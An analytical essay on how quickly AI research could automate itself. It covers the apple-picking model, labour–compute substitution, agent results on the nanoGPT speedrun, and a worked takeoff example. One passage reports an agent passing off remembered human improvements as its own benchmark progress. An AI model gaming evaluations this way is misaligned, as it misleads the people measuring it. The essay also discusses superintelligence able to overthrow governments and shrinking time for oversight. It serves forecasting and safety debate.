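One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building general AI, and that Patel had assumed AI would supply the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that AI research has many usable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in basic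 training than better designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers work on, so they fall within the self-improvement loop. This is a fair answer for basic training, but it is less convincing for skills such as video editing, which Patel himself says GPT-6 can't do for him, and for which good data may have to come from people who know the work.

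Other well-informed people are less sure. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

### Less time to respond

If the loop brings each stage forward, it also leaves less time to prepare for the next. In the five-stage example, the gap between the end of the first stage and full automation shrinks from 4 years to 2.3. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law would then be too late, though it would have been in time without the loop.

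AI could also speed up safety research, which would offset some of this, but Ord expects AI progress to move faster than technical safety work, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. Legislatures and courts are particularly hard to speed up. He adds that bigger jumps between successive models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Supporters of the softening view can partly answer this point, because partial automation is itself a warning, and without it governments might have more years to prepare but see less reason to do so.

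Christiano's recent forecasts show how a gradual takeoff can still be quick. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment (the work of making AI act as its developers intend) are ready. Mowshowitz is a little less alarmed about dates, and puts the chance of AI able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below half. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it would fail if events took longer.

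### Arriving with less hardware

The main objection to the compounding view is that a laboratory that reaches full automation early has fewer chips then, so it can run fewer AI researchers and experiments. It has also already used more of the easy software improvements to make up for the missing hardware. Both should slow progress after full automation.

This is a good objection to the claim that early automation makes progress faster after full automation, but full automation still arrives earlier. The supply of chips keeps growing, so if early automation brings that date forward by two years, then two years later the laboratory has the chips it would otherwise have started with, plus the results of two years of fully automated research. Depletion may shrink that lead but can't reverse it, as long as early automation hasn't reduced the supply of chips. Early automation may well increase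 the supply, since useful AI earns money that a laboratory can spend on hardware.

The disadvantage of arriving early also depends on how fast hardware would have grown in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues think that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. If so, waiting would have brought few extra chips, and the objection would be much weaker.

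## The case that AI collects the easy discoveries and then stalls

The compounding argument assumes that AI labour keeps adding to research as software improves. But an AI that can make only some kinds of discovery will run out of them, however cheap it becomes. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this possibility with a robot and a person picking apples from the same tree. The robot costs less but reaches only the lower branches, while the person can reach the whole tree. The apples are discoveries, such as ways to train a language model with less computing power, and the robot is an AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own. A low apple is one that AI can find, whether or not people find it easy.

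### A robot that reaches the lower branches

Let λ be the share of apples within AI's reach. (It has no connection with the exponent for parallel work, which uses the same letter.) Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The share of apples remaining is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people pick.

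Suppose AI can reach 40 percent of the apples. Spending is in thousands of dollars, r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 1, so AI is ten times as productive per dollar as people on the apples it can reach. The table shows the share of all apples picked.

| Budget | AI alone | People alone | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

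AI starts well ahead, people catch up at about $5,100, and AI alone never gets past 40 percent.

To get the best mix, a laboratory spends on AI until another dollar of AI finds no more than another dollar of human work would, then spends the rest on people. The switch comes when AI spending reaches

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

In the example, the threshold is ln 6, or about $1,790, by which point AI has picked a third of the tree. The threshold doesn't depend on how much people have already picked. The rule applies only if λ × r_A is greater than r_H; otherwise AI isn't worth using at all.

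In the model, two agents also pick fewer apples than two people. One agent or one person with $5,100 to spend picks 40 percent of the tree. Two people with that budget each would pick 64 percent, but two agents would still pick only 40 percent, because the second would search branches the first had cleared. However much a laboratory spends on AI, it can replace at most ln(1/(1−λ))/r_H of human spending, which is $5,100 here. If AI's reach rose to 90 percent, the limit would be $23,000, and at 99 percent it would be $46,000. At 100 percent there is no limit, so the largest change comes with the final step to full reach.

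### One jump for each generation

For a given amount of spending, people find a constant proportion of the discoveries that remain. AI reduces the number remaining but does not change that proportion. In the example, AI's third of the tree costs $1,790, while people would have needed about $4,050 to make the same progress. The laboratory is therefore about $2,260 ahead, and that lead stays the same however much it later spends on people.

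A better AI produces another jump in progress. If the laboratory follows the switching rule each time, raising AI's reach from λ₁ to λ₂ multiplies the number of apples remaining by (1−λ₂)/(1−λ₁), so going from 40 to 70 percent halves it. METR's simple model has a very similar expression, but in that model, halving the share of tasks left to people permanently doubles research labour. In the apple-picking model, the same change halves the remaining apples once, and progress then returns to its human pace.

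Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to tell apart in practice, since companies release models often and human discoveries open up new ones for AI. A steady series of one-time jumps can also amount to lasting acceleration. If a new model removed a third of the remaining apples every six months, the laboratory would never stall. The lasting effect of partial automation therefore depends on how quickly λ rises.

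The unchanged human pace also depends on the assumption that people keep searching the whole tree after AI has cleared the bottom. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real researchers can direct their attention, but are unsure how much difference this makes. The difference could be large. If people had spread their effort evenly and now spent all of it on the top 60 percent, they would find high apples 1.67 times as fast from then on, the same speed-up that METR's formula gives. Researchers who used to spend much of the week tuning settings would get a lasting speed-up from handing that work to AI, while those who had never bothered with tuning would get only the better settings. The model also counts only what AI discovers alone, leaving out the help it gives people with their own research.

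### Two trees with the same number of apples

The law of motion describes software with a single number, S, so it can't distinguish easy discoveries from deep ones. Suppose two trees have each lost 40 percent of their apples. AI took every low apple from the first, while people took 40 percent at every height from the second, leaving plenty of low ones. In a single-number model, the trees are identical and have the same future. In the apple-picking model, spending another $1,000 on human work yields about 6 percent of the tree's apples in either case, but spending it on AI yields nothing from the first tree and 15 percent from the second.

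Cunningham and Shetty place most earlier models in two groups. In some, including METR's, AI makes human researchers faster. In others, including Forethought's, AI already matches human researchers, and better software lets more copies run. Neither group covers AI that makes discoveries on its own but can't replace human researchers. Cunningham and Shetty fit their model into the law of motion by defining software efficiency as ln(1/share remaining) raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative human effort then multiplies efficiency by the same factor, as before, while each doubling of AI effort raises it by less and less.

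The argument that partial automation softens takeoff assumes that early AI will have used up improvements that full automation would otherwise find. But if early AI can make only the easy discoveries, the hard ones will be used up no faster than people can make them. If AI's ability then jumped in a single step from well below the hardest discoveries to all of them, AI could make every remaining discovery much more cheaply than people can, at ten times the speed per dollar in the example. A long period of partial automation could therefore do little to hasten full automation or to soften its arrival. If AI instead reached the hardest discoveries through many small steps, the last step would also be small.

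### When each harvest raises the robot

So far λ has risen only because somebody supplied a better AI. In the dynamic version, the discoveries themselves improve the next AI. Each period is one generation of models, in which AI picks everything up to height λ, and people have picked a share h of the apples above it. If F(λ) is the share of apples below that height, the total harvest is

a = F(λ) + h × (1 − F(λ))

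and the next generation's reach is b × (a − a₀). Here b is the gain in reach from each unit of harvest, and a₀ is the harvest needed before anyone can build a useful AI at all.

If human effort stays constant, progress sustains itself when b × f(λ) is above 1, the same threshold as in a chain reaction. Here f(λ) is how densely apples grow at AI's current height. At 1.2, each rise in reach is larger than the last. At 0.8, an initial rise of 5 percentage points leads to smaller and smaller rises, and progress stops after a total of 25 points. Cunningham and Shetty also express the condition in terms of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Growth is explosive if each doubling of the time horizon improves AI's research ability enough to more than double the horizon again in the next generation.

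The condition b × f(λ) > 1 applies to branches that people haven't touched. If people have already picked a share h of the apples, only the rest are new, so b × f(λ) × (1 − h) must exceed 1. When h is 0.3, the value of 1.2 falls to 0.84 and the process fades. Early human success can therefore leave AI with too few new discoveries to keep progressing.

The density of apples could also vary with height on the tree, so AI might accelerate through one stretch and stall in the next. Cunningham and Shetty think that basic training has relatively few low apples, because testing a new method may take a long and expensive run. Prompts and the tools around a finished model may have more, because improvements to them are cheaper to try. They offer the dynamic model as a proof of concept and don't estimate the density for AI research as a whole.

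### What agents have found

AI agents have already improved software that experts had worked hard on. Cunningham and Shetty report that Google's AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite and test programs, sped up an important routine in Gemini's own training by 23 percent. It also found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, beat the best human version of a routine used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold by more than 15 percent. The engineers who set the task thought it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

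In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. Many were adjustments to settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Karpathy had missed these gains when working by hand and considered them real, but not yet novel research. He wrote on Hacker News that the agent could change any of the code but seemed to default to something like tuning settings unless given more specific instructions.

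The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard, roughly that of GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the deepest human ideas was Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal values during training). It cut the time by 21 percent in one step, and developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted it.

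METR (2026) graded all 77 records by originality. Four credit an AI system alongside a human contributor, and none of those received either of the two highest grades. Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) lists every record since January 2025 and shows that the four cut the time by 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.3 percent, about 4 percent in total. METR warns against reading much into four cases, because many recent human records look similar and nobody has published how many attempts the AI systems needed.

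The same history shows how valuable easy discoveries can be. By METR's classification, the less original changes made training about 21 times faster, and all the changes together made it 31 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, the deep ideas account for a factor of only about 1.5. An AI limited to easy discoveries could therefore still be very useful. But many of the easy steps relied on deeper work done elsewhere. One contributor saved 30 percent by adopting a newly released software library that other people had built.

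In July, METR tested the apple-picking idea by giving agents up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record from March. METR also interviewed two leading contributors, whose answers implied that a 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. That cost had stayed steady while the training time halved, which fits the constant human return in the model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. Two older AI models found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The agents made most of their progress early and then levelled off, as the model predicts.

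METR calls the budget at which people overtake an agent the agent's expenditure horizon. The highest was $3,300, equivalent to 22 hours of human work. In April, Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated a week to a month for agents on problems of this kind. But METR's number is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1 percent improvement costs $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The starting record also included some improvements by AI, so there were probably fewer easy ones left to find.

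Newer models have made much more progress. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on another version of the contest, in which they could change little except the optimiser and had to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports the share of that gap each model closed, and the table below shows the results for four models.

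| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 made half its progress on the first day and the other half over the following week or so. Its returns diminished much more slowly than those of the agents in METR's test. Some of this progress may have come from memory, since all the models started behind the published record. When METR ran agents from an older starting point in the other contest, it caught one applying later human improvements from memory. Agents have also beaten a human record, though they used a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs, and the better one needed 2,930 steps, compared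 with the human record at the time of 2,990.

The best recent evidence for high apples comes from a person, Herman Brunborg, who cut the record in the main contest from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 in October 2026. Brunborg used mostly idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow each short phrase in the training text, then gave the model the most likely continuations as hints. This one change cut the time by 83 percent, slightly more than all the previous records since January 2025 put together. People and AI had missed it during years of tuning. The table may help large models less, since they can remember more text on their own. No record in the period METR studied for its cost estimate had contributed more than 8 percent, so Brunborg's result also shows that human returns are less steady than the apple-picking model assumes.

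Wider tests also show that AI can do a growing share of research tasks, but not all of them. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a later test by the company Intology, agents recovered 9.3 percent of the progress humans had made and spent most of their computing power on tuning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new test by the research group Epoch AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

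### A comparison with mathematics

Cunningham and Shetty supported their model with remarks by the mathematician Terence Tao. In early 2026 Tao described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list. AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems Paul Erdős left behind, while some six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They get over the lowest walls but are bad at making the partial progress that people use to climb higher ones. He thought the next big advance in models might bring a few more walls within range. Tao also told Patel in an interview that he expected teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

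By the autumn AI had solved major open problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. Tao was right that better models would solve more problems, but they solved some of the hardest within the year. What AI can solve at one date is therefore a poor guide to what it can solve even six months later. If λ can rise that quickly in AI research, a stall between generations might last only until the next release. The results also don't fit a single scale of difficulty well. AI solved problems that had defeated people for decades while still failing at work that people find routine, so the discoveries it can't make aren't always the ones people find hardest.

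Mathematics is weaker evidence about the cost of finding each apple, which the model represents by r_A, because proofs are much cheaper to check than new training methods. Karpathy's agent made 35 attempts for every improvement it kept, which was affordable because each took about five minutes on one chip. If each attempt had needed a $10,000 experiment, every improvement would have cost $350,000. In the example with λ at 0.4, AI stops being worth using once r_A falls from 1 to 0.25, even though it can still reach as many apples.

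People also pay for experiments, so this puts AI at a disadvantage only if it needs more experiments per discovery, as it did in the speedrun. One contributor METR interviewed had spent about $3,000 on computing power over 18 records and said that ideas were the bottleneck. For METR's agents, experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, although a single training run took less than two minutes. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would reduce that cost considerably but doubts it would lead the agents to better improvements.

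## The case that human work and experiment compute limit early gains

Partial automation might barely speed up AI research, even if there were always more discoveries to make. People still have to do whatever AI can't, and laboratories still need computing power to test ideas. If these two inputs limit the pace of research, partial automation brings full automation only slightly closer and uses up few of the improvements that full automation would otherwise find.

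### A ceiling on research capacity

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model of automation in which production needs many tasks and machines can do only some of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the model to AI research. AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, and people can do all of them. How much slow tasks hold back the rest depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can replace another. When a task's relative cost falls by 1 percent, the laboratory does σ percent more of it relative to the others. If σ is near 0, the mix hardly changes, just as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. The model assumes that σ is below 1, so no amount of automated work can fully make up for missing human work.

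Suppose AI labour is unlimited. As in METR's simple model, moving all the researchers to the remaining tasks then raises research capacity by a factor of 1/(1−α). If σ is above 0, the laboratory can also use extra automated work in place of some human work, which adds a further factor of (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Multiplying the two gives the ceiling:

maximum research capacity = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) × the human level

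With σ near 0, automating half of the tasks can at most double research capacity, and automating 90 percent can raise it at most tenfold. With σ at 0.61, the value in the paper's calibration, the limits are about sixfold and about 370-fold.

Those higher limits require unlimited AI labour. The table gives research capacity for smaller amounts of AI labour, in multiples of the laboratory's human workforce, at a σ of 0.61.

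| AI labour | Half of tasks automated | 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 |

In the first row, automating 90 percent of tasks is no better than automating half, because there is too little AI labour to spread over the extra tasks. In the last column, even AI labour equal to a thousand human workforces gets only a little over halfway to the ceiling. When σ is near 0, the ceiling is far lower, at a tenfold gain, and AI labour equal to nine human workforces is enough to reach it.

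Human work therefore keeps early gains small only if σ is low or AI labour is scarce. If σ were 0.61, a laboratory with plentiful AI labour and 90 percent of its tasks automated would have far more research capacity than people alone could supply. The gap between reported gains in coding speed and in research speed suggests a fairly low σ, though a shortage of experiments could produce the same gap.

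Research capacity here means labour, which is only one input to progress. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the ceilings of 2 and 6 at half automation would limit software progress to 1.5 and 2.7 times its speed without automation. At 90 percent automation, the ceilings of 10 and 370 would give limits of 3.5 and 26 times. Using a fixed exponent also means assuming that more labour always helps, however few experiments the laboratory can run. If labour and experiments depend on each other more closely than that, experiment compute imposes a second ceiling.

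### How far labour can replace experiments

The second ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose the two start with equal weight in research, labour rises a hundredfold, compute stays fixed, and working in parallel causes no loss. Research effort then rises as follows.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
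|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, a software intelligence explosion would require improvements to become easier to find as software advances. Human researchers could then have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

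Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If compute per employee rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

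The baseline model uses the raw amount of compute as a research input. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

The second model instead counts near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute in a leading training run. Leading models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies devoted a larger share of their spending to experiments. Companies behave that way when they can't easily do without an input. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

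Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. A constant error in Whitfill and Wu's ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

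Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption weakens their second model most, because that model holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The model also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they estimate, which by itself pushes the result towards zero. The baseline result stays well above 1 in most of their checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

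The choice between the two models depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments must grow along with leading training runs. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss ideas that help only at large scale, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. An AI researcher with little compute for experiments might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it.

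### What researchers at AI companies expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine 30 digital copies replacing each employee, each with the same skills and thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute kept growing at the recent rate.

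Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously. Even so, the researchers guessed, with high uncertainty, that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast as it is now. Similarly, with Greenblatt's constants, the 30-fold gain in thinking speed alone would make software progress about 6.5 times as fast and overall progress about 4.7 times as fast.

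The researchers disagreed about how much more a laboratory could learn from the same compute. One argued that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments provide most of the value and that AI might run more of those. AI could also avoid subtle mistakes, such as an experiment that runs correctly but answers a misguided question.

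They expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code is often most of the work. Large experiments have fewer bugs to remove, because researchers usually try them at a smaller scale first. But small experiments can give misleading results. One researcher pointed out that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. Work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or adapting a finished model to a narrow use, would avoid much of the problem.

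These guesses are about full automation, but they also suggest that a modest increase in labour might achieve little. If 900 times the labour yields 2 to 20 times the pace, and the same relation holds for smaller increases, doubling labour would speed up progress by 7 to 36 percent. An early doubling would probably speed it up more, since returns to extra labour should fall as labour becomes abundant. The interviews took place in March 2024, and the five researchers came from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

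### Three imaginary companies

Some people doubt that a vast, fast workforce would be so constrained. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much having less labour would hold back a laboratory. They imagine three companies with the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
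|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above the median | similar to a future leading laboratory | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best people and 50 times as fast. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its own year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp seems at least as large, so he expects it to bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and most likely about 20-fold. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, and the larger multiple allows for duplicated work among so many researchers.

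Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns to labour collapse near today's human level. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar amounts of compute. The aliens could doubt that human-speed researchers would help them much, for the same reasons that people doubt the benefits of faster AI.

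A possible explanation is that laboratories already balance their spending on labour and compute. A wheat farm that loses 99 percent of its water loses most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water adds little. Similarly, with the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier example, cutting labour to a tenth slows research by a factor of 5.5, while increasing it tenfold speeds research up by a factor of only 1.8. One can therefore consistently expect a severe slowdown at SlowCorp and a modest gain at AutomatedCorp.

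Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this matters much. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and 2025, which suggests research can work with very different mixes of inputs. Companies also can't simply pay for much faster employees, so there is no reason to think they have reached an ideal mix.

But the history is less reassuring if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models. Leading training runs grew along with research compute, so the number of such experiments that laboratories could run may never have risen much. A laboratory with abundant AI labour might get around this limit by aiming for a smaller final model and running many experiments close to that size. It would give up some of the benefit of its hardware in exchange for much faster software progress.

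SlowCorp may also be an unfair comparison because today's research methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that had always worked with few people and vast compute would have automated more of its searches for good settings and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but probably not as slow as a company that suddenly lost most of its staff. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that a week leaves too little time to get started, and that losing a few exceptional researchers could hurt more than gaining thousands of equals would help.

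METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled is evidence against the strictest compute limits, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for it, from 1.3 to 3 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour accounts for much of the acceleration, because compute growth did not speed up. This fits poorly with an elasticity of 0.1, at which unlimited labour would add only 8 percent to research effort, and better with 0.5, at which effort could almost double before levelling off. Davidson always thought that limits that take hold later were the most plausible kind, and he still thinks they could prevent an intelligence explosion.

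### Fast thinkers that learn slowly

The way AI learns may also limit early gains. Language models acquire most of their deeper skills during training rather than from the work they do afterwards. An automated researcher might therefore think many times faster than a person but be unable to master anything really unfamiliar until the next model is trained.

Suppose a line of research requires eight lessons, each building on the one before. If AI can learn only one lesson per model and each model takes three months to train, AI needs two years. A person who learns each lesson in two months needs sixteen months. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help, because the lessons have to be learned in order. AI could take over all the work in such a field and still be slower than the people it replaced. Routine research would speed up until its easy gains ran out, while more original research continued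 at about its old pace.

Strictly speaking, this AI has not fully automated research, because learning from unfamiliar results is itself a research task. Under this argument, research could therefore stay almost fully automated for a long time without speeding up much. It could also speed up suddenly, because a method that let AI learn quickly on the job would remove the limit. AI doing routine research might find such a method, or free human researchers to look for one.

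Patel has argued for a year and a half that weak learning abilities make AI less productive at most jobs, and he still thinks so. But he now thinks that a narrow skill at AI research could produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and so lead to models as generally capable as people. This reply is good if many small, measurable improvements can produce the missing ability, but weaker if finding that ability requires the slow, cumulative learning that AI lacks.

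### Erdil's doubts about software alone

In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, said the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about a "software-only singularity", another name for a software intelligence explosion. As Erdil describes it, the feedback loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data, and produce about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in this, and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

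Kokotajlo thinks such an explosion is more likely than not. He gives slightly better than even odds that AI research will become fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil's doubts are compatible with rapid progress. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. An earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI [artificial general intelligence] will take another 3 decades". A median of 2040 for full automation is considerably sooner, though the two milestones may differ. Someone could doubt, as Erdil does, that ten years of progress will happen in six months and still expect partial automation to double the pace of research.

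### When the last tasks fall

Human work stops limiting AI research once AI can do the last tasks that need people, so research can suddenly speed up at full automation. But a shortage of compute for experiments remains, and could keep the gains small even then.

How sudden the change is depends on σ, the ease of substituting between tasks. The table shows research labour, relative to the human level, for a laboratory whose AI labour always equals a thousand human workforces.

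| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 207 |
| 99% | 100 | 959 |
| 100% | 1,001 | 1,001 |

With σ near 0, automating the last 1 percent of tasks multiplies research labour by ten. With Greenblatt's exponent, that would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast. With σ at 0.61, the same step adds only about 4 percent to labour, because nearly all of the increase has already happened.

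AI progress therefore speeds up sharply at the end only if tasks substitute very poorly for one another. Early automation would then do little to bring full automation forward and would leave most of the easy improvements for fully automated research to find. A government watching only the pace of AI progress might see little change until AI was about to take over the last few tasks.

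## A worked example in which both effects operate

Early automation can make full automation arrive both sooner and less abruptly, as a calculation with two imaginary laboratories illustrates. Its inputs are round numbers, mostly close to the central guesses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and its results are not a forecast.

Suppose full automation needs 6 orders of magnitude more effective compute than laboratories have today. Without AI's help, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, half from hardware and half from software, so each contributes growth of about 3.2-fold a year. The hardware figure is close to an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. The software figure is near the bottom of the range of estimates, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*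 warns against trusting the exact numbers.

Full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, after allowing for depletion, while hardware keeps growing at its old rate. Total progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 8, or 4.5 orders of magnitude a year.

On path A, AI gives no help with research until it can do all of it. On path B, AI multiplies software progress by 8^(x/6), where x is the number of orders of magnitude covered so far. This multiplier doubles every two orders of magnitude and reaches 8 at full automation.

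Path A takes six years. The time for path B comes from a method Ord uses for growth curves in general, which is to divide each small step by the speed at that point and add up the results:

time = ∫₀⁶ dx / (0.5 + 0.5 × 8^(x/6)) ≈ 3.3 years

| Distance covered | Software uplift on B | Total pace on B, per year | Years taken on A | Years taken on B | Supplied by software on B | Supplied by hardware on B |
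|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Distances, paces and contributions are in orders of magnitude.

### Earlier and smoother

The second half of the distance takes three years on path A and about 1.1 years on path B. Early help hastens takeoff by that measure and by the date of full automation.

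The change at full automation is much smaller on path B. Effective compute grows by 4.5 orders of magnitude in the year after full automation on both paths, but in the year before, it grows by 1 order of magnitude on path A and about 2.9 on path B. The pace of software progress jumps eightfold overnight on path A but doesn't jump on path B, where the uplift has already reached 8.

Path B therefore fits both descriptions, but it is smooth only compared with an overnight jump. A year before full automation, its total pace is 2.0 orders of magnitude a year, so the pace more than doubles in the last twelve months.

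The amount of warning depends on the point from which it is measured. Measured from the halfway point in effective compute, path B gives 1.9 years less warning than path A. But a government might start preparing only when it sees AI double the pace of software progress. That happens 1.7 years before full automation on path B but not before full automation on path A, where the government would get no warning.

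### What early discoveries use up

The example has so far used the same eightfold speed-up for both paths, but path B has used up more of the possible software improvements by full automation. At that point, software has supplied 3.0 orders of magnitude on path A and about 4.3 on path B. If 14 orders of magnitude were available at the start, 11 remain on path A and about 9.7 on path B.

The difference of 1.3 orders of magnitude comes from the hardware growth that path B misses by reaching full automation 2.7 years sooner. Hardware grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so path B reaches full automation with about 1/22 as much hardware as path A.
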